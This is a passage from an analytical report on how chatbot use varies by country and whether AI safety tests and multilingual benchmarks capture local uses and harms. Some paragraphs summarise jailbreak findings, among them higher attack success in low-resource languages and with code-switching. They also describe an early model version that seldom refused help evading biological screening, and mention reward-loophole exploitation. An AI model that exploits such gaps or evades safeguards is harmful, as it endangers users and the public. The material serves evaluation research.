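The top and bottom rows use the same definitions of work, coursework and personal use, so most of the gap between them must come from who uses each product and who was in each sample. Software accounts for 45.2% of the occupational tasks Indians bring to Claude, the highest share in the world, and more than half of India's Claude use comes from Delhi and three states with large technology industries. OpenAI counts messages instead of conversations, and people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of its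 Indian messages. A test of "Indian use" based on the top row would be very different from one based on the bottom row.

The proportions also change quickly. On ChatGPT in India, work was the main use until early 2025. On Claude worldwide, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic (2026) attributes this partly to school holidays and partly to an influx of more casual users. A later report by Anthropic (2026) puts personal use at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, with the largest difference in high-income countries.

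The languages people use with AI have probably changed most since the Copilot data was collected. In 2024, people in Asia and Africa used English with Copilot more than their countries' knowledge of English would predict, and African languages hardly appeared. Daepp and Slaughter compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on a test translated into that language. Languages other than English were rare unless the average score was at least about 65, and the five African languages in the comparison averaged 41.3.

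By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic were the most common of these languages, although two years earlier Arabic had been less than a hundredth as common as English on Copilot. The number of users has grown by the largest percentage in Africa and Asia. The early adopters of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to today's new users.

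### Questions from rural Rwanda

Few of the people in these records are likely to be very poor. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to people in poverty, offered recipients in rural Rwanda a chatbot alongside its usual single payment of about $1,000. The chatbot ran on ChatGPT, and people used it through WhatsApp. GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026) describes what they used it for.

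The staff had three uses in mind: planning how to spend the cash, thinking through business ideas, and answering questions about GiveDirectly's programme. Recipients did use it for all three, asking, for example, how to look after livestock and how to get fruit to a more distant market. But they soon moved on to other matters. One person wrote, "Why does my child cough at night?" Others asked about conflicts with a spouse, how many neighbours to be cautious about, and how to avoid being cheated by livestock traders.

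Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 recipients had 21,169 interactions with the chatbot, or about 25 each. This count includes voice notes, photos and menu taps, so the number of actual questions was smaller. GiveDirectly does not report the share of interactions on each subject, so it is unclear how often family troubles came up. Use was heaviest in the late morning, in mid-afternoon and at about nine in the evening, after offices and clinics had closed. The title, "The robots work at night," comes from a recipient in a focus group.

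GiveDirectly's staff think people confided in the chatbot partly because it is not human and so could not judge them or gossip in a close-knit community. But staff can review the conversations, and they tell people this at enrolment. Some recipients may have kept their most sensitive questions from an organisation that was giving them money, even though it told them that using the chatbot would not affect their payments.

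As in the M-PESA pilot, people used existing functions for more than the organisers had in mind. The family questions fell outside GiveDirectly's main plan, but they did not take the charity wholly by surprise. It had chosen an unrestricted chatbot, while many other organisations restrict theirs to set subjects. It had also prepared for some questions outside its three uses by having the chatbot refer people to a call centre when they mentioned self-harm or abuse.

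### Standing in for professionals

People may also use chatbots for larger tasks where professional help is scarce. Popken and Raman (2026), in *Building LLMs?*, report on interviews with 56 people in 24 countries about the use of language models in law, education and journalism. They found that practitioners in the Global South tended to use the models more ambitiously than those in the North, who were more wary. Where institutions were short of staff, the models had begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. Padilla's ruling in Cartagena fits this description.

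Several published examples fit less well. Small-claims tribunals in Singapore use a chatbot to explain procedures to people without a lawyer, and a tutoring program in the United Arab Emirates translates lessons between English and Arabic. Both are substantial uses, but a lack of money or equipment probably does not explain them, because both countries are rich and the Singapore tribunals are designed to work without lawyers. In South Africa and India, journalists use models to write routine sports reports, which is useful but not very daring.

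Mexico is a better example of how local conditions affect AI use. One teacher had students ask ChatGPT maths and physics questions and then check its answers for mistakes. Elsewhere in the country, some schools have only one computer. The study averaged little more than two interviewees per country, so it can show that such uses exist, but it is weak evidence that the South as a whole is bolder than the North.

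### How local are these uses?

GiveDirectly plays down the novelty of what it saw, saying that recipients "use it the way people use AI everywhere". *In 2025, Nigerians used AI for therapy, breakups, and everything in between* (2025), an article from the African technology news site TechCabal, also describes uses that would not seem out of place in London. The site asked seven Nigerians about the most ridiculous things they had used AI for that year. A designer in Lagos had worked through a heartbreak with a chatbot, a marketer had asked for help in letting a kind man down gently, and an IT worker had used Claude to write a term paper for a whole study group.

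A use of AI can be local in three ways, and the evidence for each is very different. It can be something people elsewhere don't do at all. It can be familiar but make up a much larger or smaller share of AI use there than elsewhere. Or it can be familiar, but the quality of the answer can matter more in one place than in another.

Beeping was a new kind of use, at least for people who knew the telephone only as a way to talk. None of the AI studies contains an equally clear case. The question about how many neighbours to be cautious of is unusual, but it is still a request for advice about whom to trust. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe people mixing disclosure with requests, which they contrast with how people use search engines. But this mixture appears in all four of their countries and in TechCabal's interviews, so it does not seem specific to one place.

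However, most of these studies are poorly suited to detecting a new kind of use. To protect privacy, Anthropic's January report shows a group of similar requests only if it contains at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. It also excludes countries with fewer than 200 sampled conversations from its comparisons. A practice confined to one small country could easily fall below both limits. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella worked with smaller numbers, but they merged 500 narrow groups in each country into about 50 broad ones, and between 5% and 9% of conversations fit none of these.

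The names of the groups can also hide what people are doing. "Urdu–English translation" describes the input and output, but the text might be a student's essay, a letter to an employer or a scammer's message to a victim. Zain's count of missed calls similarly didn't show what people were using them for.

These statistics are especially likely to leave out misuse. Anthropic removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible safety violations before it analysed the January sample. OpenAI left banned users out of its figures on how people's use changes over time. The Clickworker participants chose to share their histories with researchers, which someone running a fraud would have good reason not to do. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how common local misuse is from its absence in these statistics.

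There is much stronger evidence that the mix of uses differs between countries. On two companies' products, schoolwork makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. OpenAI reports that Indians ask ChatGPT about coding at nearly three times the median country's rate. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which draws on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, suggests that people's hopes differ too. Daepp and Slaughter note that its interviewees in poorer regions were more likely to picture AI as a way to learn or start a business, while those in richer regions thought more of managing their lives.

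Translation, homework and coding are already on every evaluator's list, but a test can include a use and still give it too little weight for some users. Translation between Urdu and English was the most common use among the Pakistanis who gave their histories. In a test weighted by worldwide use, it would be a tiny item, and a model could do it badly with hardly any effect on the total score.

Differences in stakes are harder to measure because they do not show up in the text of a conversation. A parent in any country might ask why a child coughs at night. A parent who lives near a clinic can have the answer checked the next morning, but in rural Rwanda the clinic may be far away or too expensive, which makes a correct answer more useful and a wrong one more dangerous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make a similar point about health questions in India, Brazil and Pakistan, which have far fewer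 doctors per person than rich countries.

The stakes can also be high in rich countries, where some people lack good medical advice too. An American freelancer told Anthropic that Claude had helped lead to a correct diagnosis after more than nine years of wrong ones. None of these studies checked whether the answers were right or what people did with them. GiveDirectly plans to compare recipients who get only cash with those who also get the chatbot, but it will judge the results by economic measures, which would not show whether the parent got good advice about the cough.

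## What do tests before release cover now?

AI companies check how well their models answer patients' questions. A system card is the long report on testing that a company publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model it released in September, reports a score of 66.7% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with more than 48,000 marking criteria written by experts. That score covers all the conversations together, so it does not show how good the advice would be for a parent in rural Rwanda who cannot reach a clinic.

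### Thresholds for catastrophe

Companies reserve their strictest tests for a short list of catastrophes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set out which dangers belong on the list and how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Fable 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company also assesses how much a model could speed up AI research and the risk of catastrophe if the model acts against its developers' intentions.

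OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks three dangers: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a model at the Critical level as one that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

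None of these definitions mentions a country or a language. CB-1 describes a type of user, but only by technical skill. Leaving out country and language makes sense for dangers that vary little from place to place.

The thresholds are also less exact than they sound, and even for the most closely studied dangers, a lot depends on the evaluators' judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discusses how Anthropic tested the next version of the model, which came out in November. Teams worked through research scenarios with the model's help. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, agreed with the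 decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it.

### Languages and users in the system cards

Language does play a part in the more routine safety tests. Anthropic sends its models requests that break its usage policy, in 16 areas of that policy, and measures how often the reply avoids helping. It also checks whether the models refuse legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. Its tests of knowledge cover many more languages than either of these:

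| Test | Languages | Result for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | 94.67% harmless replies through the API, 99.53% on claude.ai |
| Legitimate requests on sensitive subjects | The same seven | 0% refused through the API, 0.34% on claude.ai |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 42, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa | 94.0% correct |
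| Knowledge grounded in Indian culture (MILU) | English and ten Indian languages | 93.0% correct |

The API lets other companies build the model into their own products. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's website, standing instructions steer the model towards safer answers.

None of the seven languages in the harm tests originated in sub-Saharan Africa, though many Africans use Arabic, English or French. The tests also leave out Spanish and Portuguese, two of the most common languages on ChatGPT. This is a serious gap for Latin America, but it also affects Spain and Portugal, so the gaps in language coverage are not limited to countries outside the West.

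Fable 5.1's knowledge scores suggest that it knows a great deal in Yoruba, far more than the models of 2024 did. That knowledge could also make it more useful to a Yoruba-speaking fraudster. The scores don't measure whether it would refuse to help, and Anthropic's main harm test doesn't check this either.

Anthropic publishes one overall result for the seven languages, so a weak result in one language can go unnoticed. If each language supplied a seventh of the harmful requests, the model could score only 63% in Hindi through the API and 100% in the other six languages, and the average would still be about 94.7%. On claude.ai, the average is so high that, under the same assumption, no language could score below about 96.7%. The overall result is therefore fairly reassuring for people who use Anthropic's own website, but much less so for people who use another company's product built on the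 model.

In the longer tests, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over a whole conversation. Several of these tests cover dangers that are familiar well beyond the rich West. In the tests of political influence campaigns, for example, users try to profile dissidents or adapt a government's messages for new audiences. In the child-safety tests, some users try to present child marriage as normal. The model being tested argued against this view while acknowledging the underlying causes of the practice.

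Other details are specific to a particular place. When a conversation on claude.ai shows signs of an eating disorder, the standing instructions tell the model to refer the user to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders. This is an American charity, so someone in Nairobi would need a different number.

OpenAI takes many of its test cases from real conversations. Its production benchmarks represent difficult exchanges that earlier models did not handle well, including some where signs of self-harm or violence emerge gradually. Separate tests check whether the model applies stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional dependence. In explaining how it chose the cases, OpenAI mentions their difficulty but not where they came from.

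This method could bring unforeseen uses into the tests because ChatGPT's users are now so widely spread. But someone must first recognise that an answer was bad, which is easy when a model gives instructions for a violent attack and harder when it gives fluent but mistaken advice about Colombian insurance law.

### Whose harms do the benchmarks measure?

Researchers outside the companies have built many safety benchmarks that cover languages other than English. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 measure safety and 10 measure general ability.

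Only two of the 37 benchmarks are translated entirely from English. Native speakers wrote or supplied all the material for eight, two are entirely synthetic, and the other 25 mix these methods. Many of the mixed benchmarks also begin with English material, so English influences more than the two translated ones. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages.

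Translation can change a test or leave part of it out. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, first used ChatGPT to translate its questions, but ChatGPT refused to translate some of the unsafe ones and altered others. SafetyBench then switched to another translation service, but dropped a category of politically sensitive questions because the Chinese and English answers differed too much.

A good translation can also carry over a foreign idea of harm. Mustafa and Wu score 12 of the 27 safety benchmarks as applying Western categories of harm unchanged, eight as adapting them, and seven as using categories developed locally. The adaptations can be shallow. CultureGuard, for example, replaces references to American Social Security numbers with references to Aadhaar, India's identity scheme, but keeps the Western list of harms.

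Mustafa scored all the benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them. Their scores matched exactly only 51% of the time. Agreement was good on whether the categories were local (0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but poor on to what extent the material came from native speakers (0.21). They later tightened several definitions, but the finding about categories is still more dependable than the one about native speakers.

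The locally developed benchmarks cover topics that a translator would have no reason to add. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items for BengaliMoralBench, including questions about good manners during power cuts and the difference between *zakat*, the alms that Islam requires, and voluntary charity. IndoSafety adds seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila, the national philosophy. These two categories also show a danger in local lists, because what an Indonesian official regards as harmful separatism may be legitimate politics to a Papuan activist.

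Mixed and informal speech gets the least attention. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 don't account for dialect or code-switching (mixing languages in one sentence). Only seven of the 27 focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten ability benchmarks. Anthropic also tests for knowledge in far more languages than it tests for harm.

Filters for harmful text can perform very differently across languages. RabakBench, a benchmark for Singapore, scores these filters from 0 to 100% on how well they catch harmful messages without raising false alarms. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a commercial product, scored 66.5% in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 0.06% in Chinese. Averaging the two scores would hide the fact that the filter was almost useless in Chinese.

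Good local tests take money and organisation. AfriHate, which covers hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. Professionals who adapted prompts for RTP-LX, which covers 28 languages, earned between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, a week's work by 30 people would cost roughly $23,000 to $65,000, not counting recruitment and checking their work. That could strain a university department, but it is a modest sum for a company that trains leading models.

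### Local experts in a shared benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is trying to share this work among several countries. Its partners include AI Verify in Singapore, the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Seoul National University, South Korea's AI safety institute, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. By early 2026 they had assembled more than 7,000 prompts that combine a picture with text, drawn from four places. MLCommons planned to release a first version that summer.

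In one prompt from Singapore, a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. A good answer includes a warning, because the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for attending to someone's death. Another kind of case involves a shopper who photographs an unfamiliar bottle and asks whether the contents are safe to drink. The bottle might hold a local drink, a syrup that needs diluting, or cleaning fluid. A wrong answer about the bottle could poison someone, which is a more serious harm than the embarrassment that giving the clock would cause.

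Partners in each place decide what a good answer is there, although many prompts are translated from English. A benchmark can therefore start in English without importing a Western idea of harm, as long as local people choose the situations and judge the answers. The project aims to cover at least six regions, all in East and South Asia, so it will not fill the gaps in Africa or Latin America even if it succeeds.

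### The dispute over African harms

Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Orembo's *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what an AI system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a weapon. Deployment risks depend on who uses the system, on whom, and what the people affected can do about it. For example, a credit-scoring system might shut informal workers out of borrowing, or an automated welfare system might offer no way to appeal.

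Orembo accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but argues that a model can pass every test for them and still do harm in a new setting. Many safety rules also depend on somebody acting on a warning. A published report of a model's faults is much less useful where courts, regulators and journalists are too weak to respond to it.

Government AI safety institutes test some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies, and they also concentrate on model risks. OpenAI reports that Britain's institute tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and how well people can monitor its reasoning. Few countries in the Global South belong to the institutes' international network, though Kenya does. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could afford to build one alone.

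The companies' documents support part of this charge. Their thresholds for catastrophe do not vary by place, and Anthropic's main harm test includes no language native to sub-Saharan Africa. But "cannot see" is too strong for a company that tests its models' knowledge in Yoruba and their resistance to arguments for child marriage.

Testing a chatbot before release also can't cover several of Orembo's examples. A credit-scoring system may not use a general-purpose model, and only the lender knows which applicants it turns away. But developers could test for some errors in medical translation. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel which reported that machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A nurse who speaks the language could help a developer look for that error before release.

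Defenders of the present approach can argue that testers should spend the most on the most severe risks. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill people in every country, including those with no safety institute, so preventing this protects Kenyans as much as Californians. A company that tried to test all of the world's thousands of languages and countless local situations would also have less time for dangers that could kill millions.

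Concentrated testing can lead to quick fixes. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how outside biosecurity specialists received the model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused such requests throughout, so the fix strengthened the model's own refusals as a backup to the filters.

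But a danger that is the same everywhere can still require tests in many languages, because an attacker will use whichever language works. In tests with MultiJail, models produced harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. In another of the benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, mixing languages within a sentence made attacks 46.7% more successful than attacks in English alone. The MultiJail result dates from 2024, and newer models may have closed much of the gap. Anyone who puts severity first has good reason to want those models tested in low-resource languages to find out.

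The other main argument for the present approach is that application builders are better placed to test whether a model suits local conditions. A hospital in Kampala knows its patients and the treatments it can offer, while Anthropic does not. GiveDirectly did some of this work in Rwanda when it set up call-centre referrals for its chatbot.

Much of the safety work falls to builders. In Anthropic's long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% of the time on claude.ai but only 60% of the time through the API without standing instructions. Anthropic encourages builders to add comparable safeguards, but a small company in Kampala may not have the staff or money to write good instructions and test them in Luganda.

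Many people also use a chatbot directly, with no separate builder to adapt it. When Padilla asked ChatGPT his legal questions in Cartagena, OpenAI had made both the model and the application, so nobody else could test whether it suited a Colombian court.

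## Why can a sound test miss a use nobody listed?

Before Padilla asked ChatGPT about health insurance, OpenAI could have tested it on every use its staff could think of, measured each failure rate correctly, and still predicted its performance in Cartagena poorly. Engineers who study software reliability know that two people can run the same program and meet very different numbers of failures if they use it for different things. Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that evaluators should treat chatbots the same way.

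A model's expected failure rate for a group of people is the sum, over all their uses, of each use's share multiplied by its failure rate:

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

Here p₁ is the first use's share of all use, f₁ is how often the model fails at it, and so on down the list. The shares add up to 100% and form the use distribution, which reliability engineers call an operational profile.

Suppose a model has three uses, A, B and C. The lab expects people to spend 70% of their time on A and 30% on B, and has never thought of C. In one country, C is the most common use.

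| Use | Failure rate | Share the laboratory assumes | Local share | Part of the laboratory's estimate | Part of the true local rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 70% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| B | 2% | 30% | 30% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Total | | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 4.9% |

Local people meet nearly four times as many failures as the laboratory expects, although it made no mistake in any test it ran.

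Finding and fixing many faults may not help these people much either. Zhao cites an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that appears every five years. How often a fault appears depends on what people do with the program, so one that is rare in California could appear every day in Nairobi.

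### Wrong weights and missing uses

The laboratory has the wrong proportions of A and B, and it has left out C. Usage data can correct the proportions. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on systems built from several models, describes a way to do this that keeps the remaining uncertainty visible in the final result. Evaluators count the logged requests in each category and express each share as a range, which narrows as the log grows.

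In the example, A and B are equally common locally. If the laboratory reweights its results to match, it gets half of 1% plus half of 2%, or 1.5%. That is the correct rate for A and B together, but it is barely closer to 4.9%. Zhao writes that weighting "cannot replace observations from excluded regions".

Learning C's share of local use would not be enough to determine the overall failure rate, because the laboratory never tested C. If a survey showed that share to be 40%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the model never failed at C, to 40.9%, if it always did.

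Usage data can also hide a use nobody listed. Suppose C looks like B, and the software that sorts conversations puts both in the same category. The log then shows 30% A and 70% B, and the laboratory calculates a rate of 1.7% from plenty of local data, with no sign that anything is wrong. The broad categories in published usage statistics create this risk.

Once somebody has thought of C, testing it is easy. If C fails 10% of the time, 29 test cases would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

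Running more tests on A and B, however, would reveal nothing about C. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions that a safety test must meet: enough trials, test inputs that resemble real use, and results that carry over to inputs outside the test. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts are enough to meet one standard for a fairly common harm. A model that produced harmful output 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of producing none across all 299. Extending that run to 299,000 prompts about A and B would still provide no evidence about C.

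Zhao accepts that most evaluations are not meant to estimate everyday failure rates, and compares the two purposes of testing to driving lessons and a driving exam. An instructor makes a learner repeat the hardest manoeuvres to find weaknesses, while an examiner wants to know how the learner will drive on ordinary roads. Red teaming is more like the lessons. But just as an instructor who has never seen a mountain road may not think to practise hairpin bends, red teamers may not think to test uses they have never encountered.

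### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a sample misses, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. To apply it to chatbots, evaluators would sort a random sample of conversations into kinds, then divide the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the number of conversations in the sample. If 40 kinds appear once in a sample of 2,000 conversations, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 2% of all conversations belong to kinds missing from the sample.

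To see why this works, suppose we remove one conversation at random from the sample of 2,000. Because 40 of the 2,000 are the only ones of their kind, there is a 2% chance that the other 1,999 contain no match. The next conversation to arrive should have about the same chance of being a new kind. The missing 2% would have to consist of many rare kinds, because a single use with a 2% share would almost certainly have appeared in a sample of 2,000.

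Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to software testing. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults, on six programs for more than eight months in total. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer ran for longer, but they covered only behaviour that the fuzzer could reach.

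The estimate has a similar limit when the sample consists of people's conversations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) formally defines the estimate for independent draws from a single distribution. Under that condition, its bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, according to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017). But a larger sample does not help if some people have no chance of being in it, such as customers of a Nairobi business that runs its own copy of DeepSeek.

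A sample may include people from small countries, but too few to affect the result. Suppose a country supplies one in every thousand conversations and C makes up 40% of its use. A worldwide sample of 2,000 would contain about two conversations from that country and would have a 45% chance of containing no example of C. The 2% estimate could be correct worldwide, where C makes up only 0.04% of use, and still be useless for that country.

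The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluators sort the conversations. If they put 2,000 conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories, probably no category would contain just one, and the estimate would then be zero, however many new things people were doing. Good–Turing therefore needs the narrow groups that bottom-up discovery produces, and even then someone has to decide when two conversations are of the same kind.

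The estimate also does not show how serious the unseen uses are. The missing 2% could be unusual poems or unusual frauds. An evaluator would account for severity by multiplying each term in the sum by the harm a failure causes. If a use with a share of 0.1% failed 10% of the time, and each failure were a thousand times as harmful as one in A, that use would do about fourteen times as much harm as A does at a share of 70%. Zhao therefore warns that a low average failure rate does not establish that a system is safe. The average is even less informative when there are deliberate attackers, because they change their requests in response to the defences they meet.

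### When the failure rate changes with the place

So far, the example has treated the failure rates of A, B and C as fixed properties of the model. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives reasons to doubt this. The paper discusses programs that help with decisions such as hiring and bail, and describes several traps that designers fall into when they ignore the setting in which people use a program.

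The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is good. For example, a program may score how likely defendants are to miss their court date, and its designers may guarantee that the scores keep racial disparities below a certain level. But a judge decides who goes free, and if the judge follows the scores only some of the time, or departs from them more for one group than another, the guarantee may no longer hold. A test of ChatGPT's legal answers has the same weakness, because its result would be the same whether a judge checked the answers, as Padilla said he did, or copied them unread.

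The portability trap is assuming that what works in one social setting will work in another. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from Madeleine Akrich, who studied French-designed generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity.

Both traps can change the numbers in the example. Suppose A is medical advice that leads to a bad outcome 1% of the time when a nurse reviews it but 5% when nobody does. If no nurse is available locally, the true rate rises from 4.9% to 6.1%, even though the model gives the same answers.

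Selbst and colleagues think that statistical methods for moving a model from one setting to another oversimplify context by treating it as only a change in the proportions of the data. An evaluator could respond by dividing A into advice with a nurse and advice without one, and the formula would work again. But the evaluator can do this only after somebody notices that the nurse matters, which is much like having to discover C. The criticism is therefore more a warning about how hard it is to write the list than a refutation of the formula.

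No list could include everything about a place, but Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers include at least one social element, such as an institution, along with the technical ones. For a legal chatbot, that could mean testing both whether its answers are correct and whether judges who use it reach sound rulings.

*Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) applies both traps to safety tests of leading models. For instance, a safety plan may depend on a person who watches the system and steps in, but only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The paper concedes that no evaluation can cover every combination of circumstances, but argues that evaluators should cover more of them than they do now.

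### Could broad tests cover uses nobody named?

Evaluators may not need a complete list of uses, because many uses draw on a much smaller number of skills. They can learn something about student essays, letters to employers and messages to relatives from a good test of translation between Urdu and English, even if nobody listed all three. If a model failed equally often at everything, the shares would not matter, and tests of A and B would give the right failure rate for C.

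This argument is strongest when a model cannot do something. If a model cannot get a novice past the difficult steps in making a poison, it cannot do so for a plot that nobody foresaw. But as models improve, evaluators can rely less on inability. Once a model can give real help with a weapon, as Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 can, its developer has to depend on safeguards, and it matters more who might try to get around them and how.

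Similar everyday tasks can have very different failure rates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining test results according to how people use a model. In the paper's evaluation, Zhao reports, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. People who asked nine of the easier questions for every harder one would get correct answers about 87% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, that would fall to about 59%. Someone who saw only the higher score might well think the test had covered reading comprehension.

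GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones leave less room for such gaps. Fable 5.1 averages 94% across 42 languages, which is possible only if it does well in most of them. Still, there is some evidence that models do worse on unfamiliar requests. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared the examples that teach models to follow instructions with what people later asked, and found that larger differences were associated with worse performance. This is a correlation, and the project used only about 1,200 hours on a single processor, so it is weak evidence about the largest models.

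Ireri and colleagues support the broad approach on one important point. They looked for forms of misalignment peculiar to Africa and concluded that there are probably none. A model that learns to exploit loopholes in its training goal does so for the same mathematical reasons everywhere. They expect African conditions, such as languages with little training data, to expose these general faults rather than create new ones. If so, a laboratory does not need a separate theory of misalignment for each country, but it may need to test in unfamiliar conditions to find faults that concern everyone.

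### How far does the comparison with phones hold?

People found uses for mobile phones that nobody had listed, but chatbots differ from phones in ways that affect what evaluators should learn from this example.

A phone in 2005 did a few things, such as ringing, sending texts and displaying a caller's number, and users had to build new practices from those. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so its developers are far less able to list everything people might do with it. This strengthens the case for also looking for uses they didn't list.

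The provider's central control mostly weakens the comparison with mobile phones. OpenAI can read people's requests and learn far more from them than Zain could from missed calls. If something goes wrong, it can also change the model for everybody at once, without waiting for people to buy new handsets. This works only for models the provider runs. A central change also reaches every country, so a fix for one group can break a use that another depends on, and Zhao notes that any such change can make earlier test results out of date.

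Unlike a phone network, which connects a swindler's calls like anyone else's, a chatbot can also refuse to write the swindler's script. This makes an incomplete list of uses less dangerous than it was with phones when the misuse is recognisable. Refusal helps less when the request looks innocent, such as translating a payment notice. The model may also turn away someone with a good reason for an unusual request, which is a kind of failure that phones did not have.

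The best reason not to wait for users to reveal what they do is that some uses could do graver harm than beeping did. Beeping cost the networks money, and they had years to respond. A model that gives expert help with a weapon could do irreversible damage the first time someone uses it that way. But the most extreme dangers vary least from place to place, so this argument supports early testing more than local testing.

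Whether a harm counts as extreme depends partly on where it happens. Ireri and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output and 150% of Kenya's. They propose a threshold of 5% of a country's output instead, or roughly $6.5 billion for Kenya. But under that rule, a loss of about $40 million would count as severe in São Tomé and Príncipe, and a company could hardly run separate tests for every risk of that size. Even so, an event too small to meet the companies' financial threshold could ruin a country.

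Kentaro Toyama, who studies technology and poverty, would expect much of the phone record to repeat itself. *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (Toyama, 2011) argues that technology multiplies what people already want to do and are able to do, but cannot supply an intention or ability they lack. Richer people gain more from it because they have better access, more education and connections, and often different motives. Toyama asks readers to imagine giving a researcher and a poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and one day to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise more, and the difference would not come from the computer.

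Toyama's main evidence comes from telecentres, public computer rooms that governments and charities set up in poor villages. Supporters expected them to bring education, medical advice and higher incomes. One helped a farmer in southern India save an okra crop, but many closed within a few years, and young men mostly used them for games and films. The few that did well usually had a capable and committed person in charge.

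If Toyama is right, new uses should be easier to predict than they seem. Kenyans were already sending cash home in parcels before M-PESA gave them a faster way, so someone who knew this could have listed sending money home as a likely use. The theory also implies that the same answer is worth more to a person who can check it and act on it, a difference that an evaluator who scores only the answer would miss. Its weakness is that almost any outcome can look like amplification afterwards, because one can usually find some earlier wish or ability that fits.

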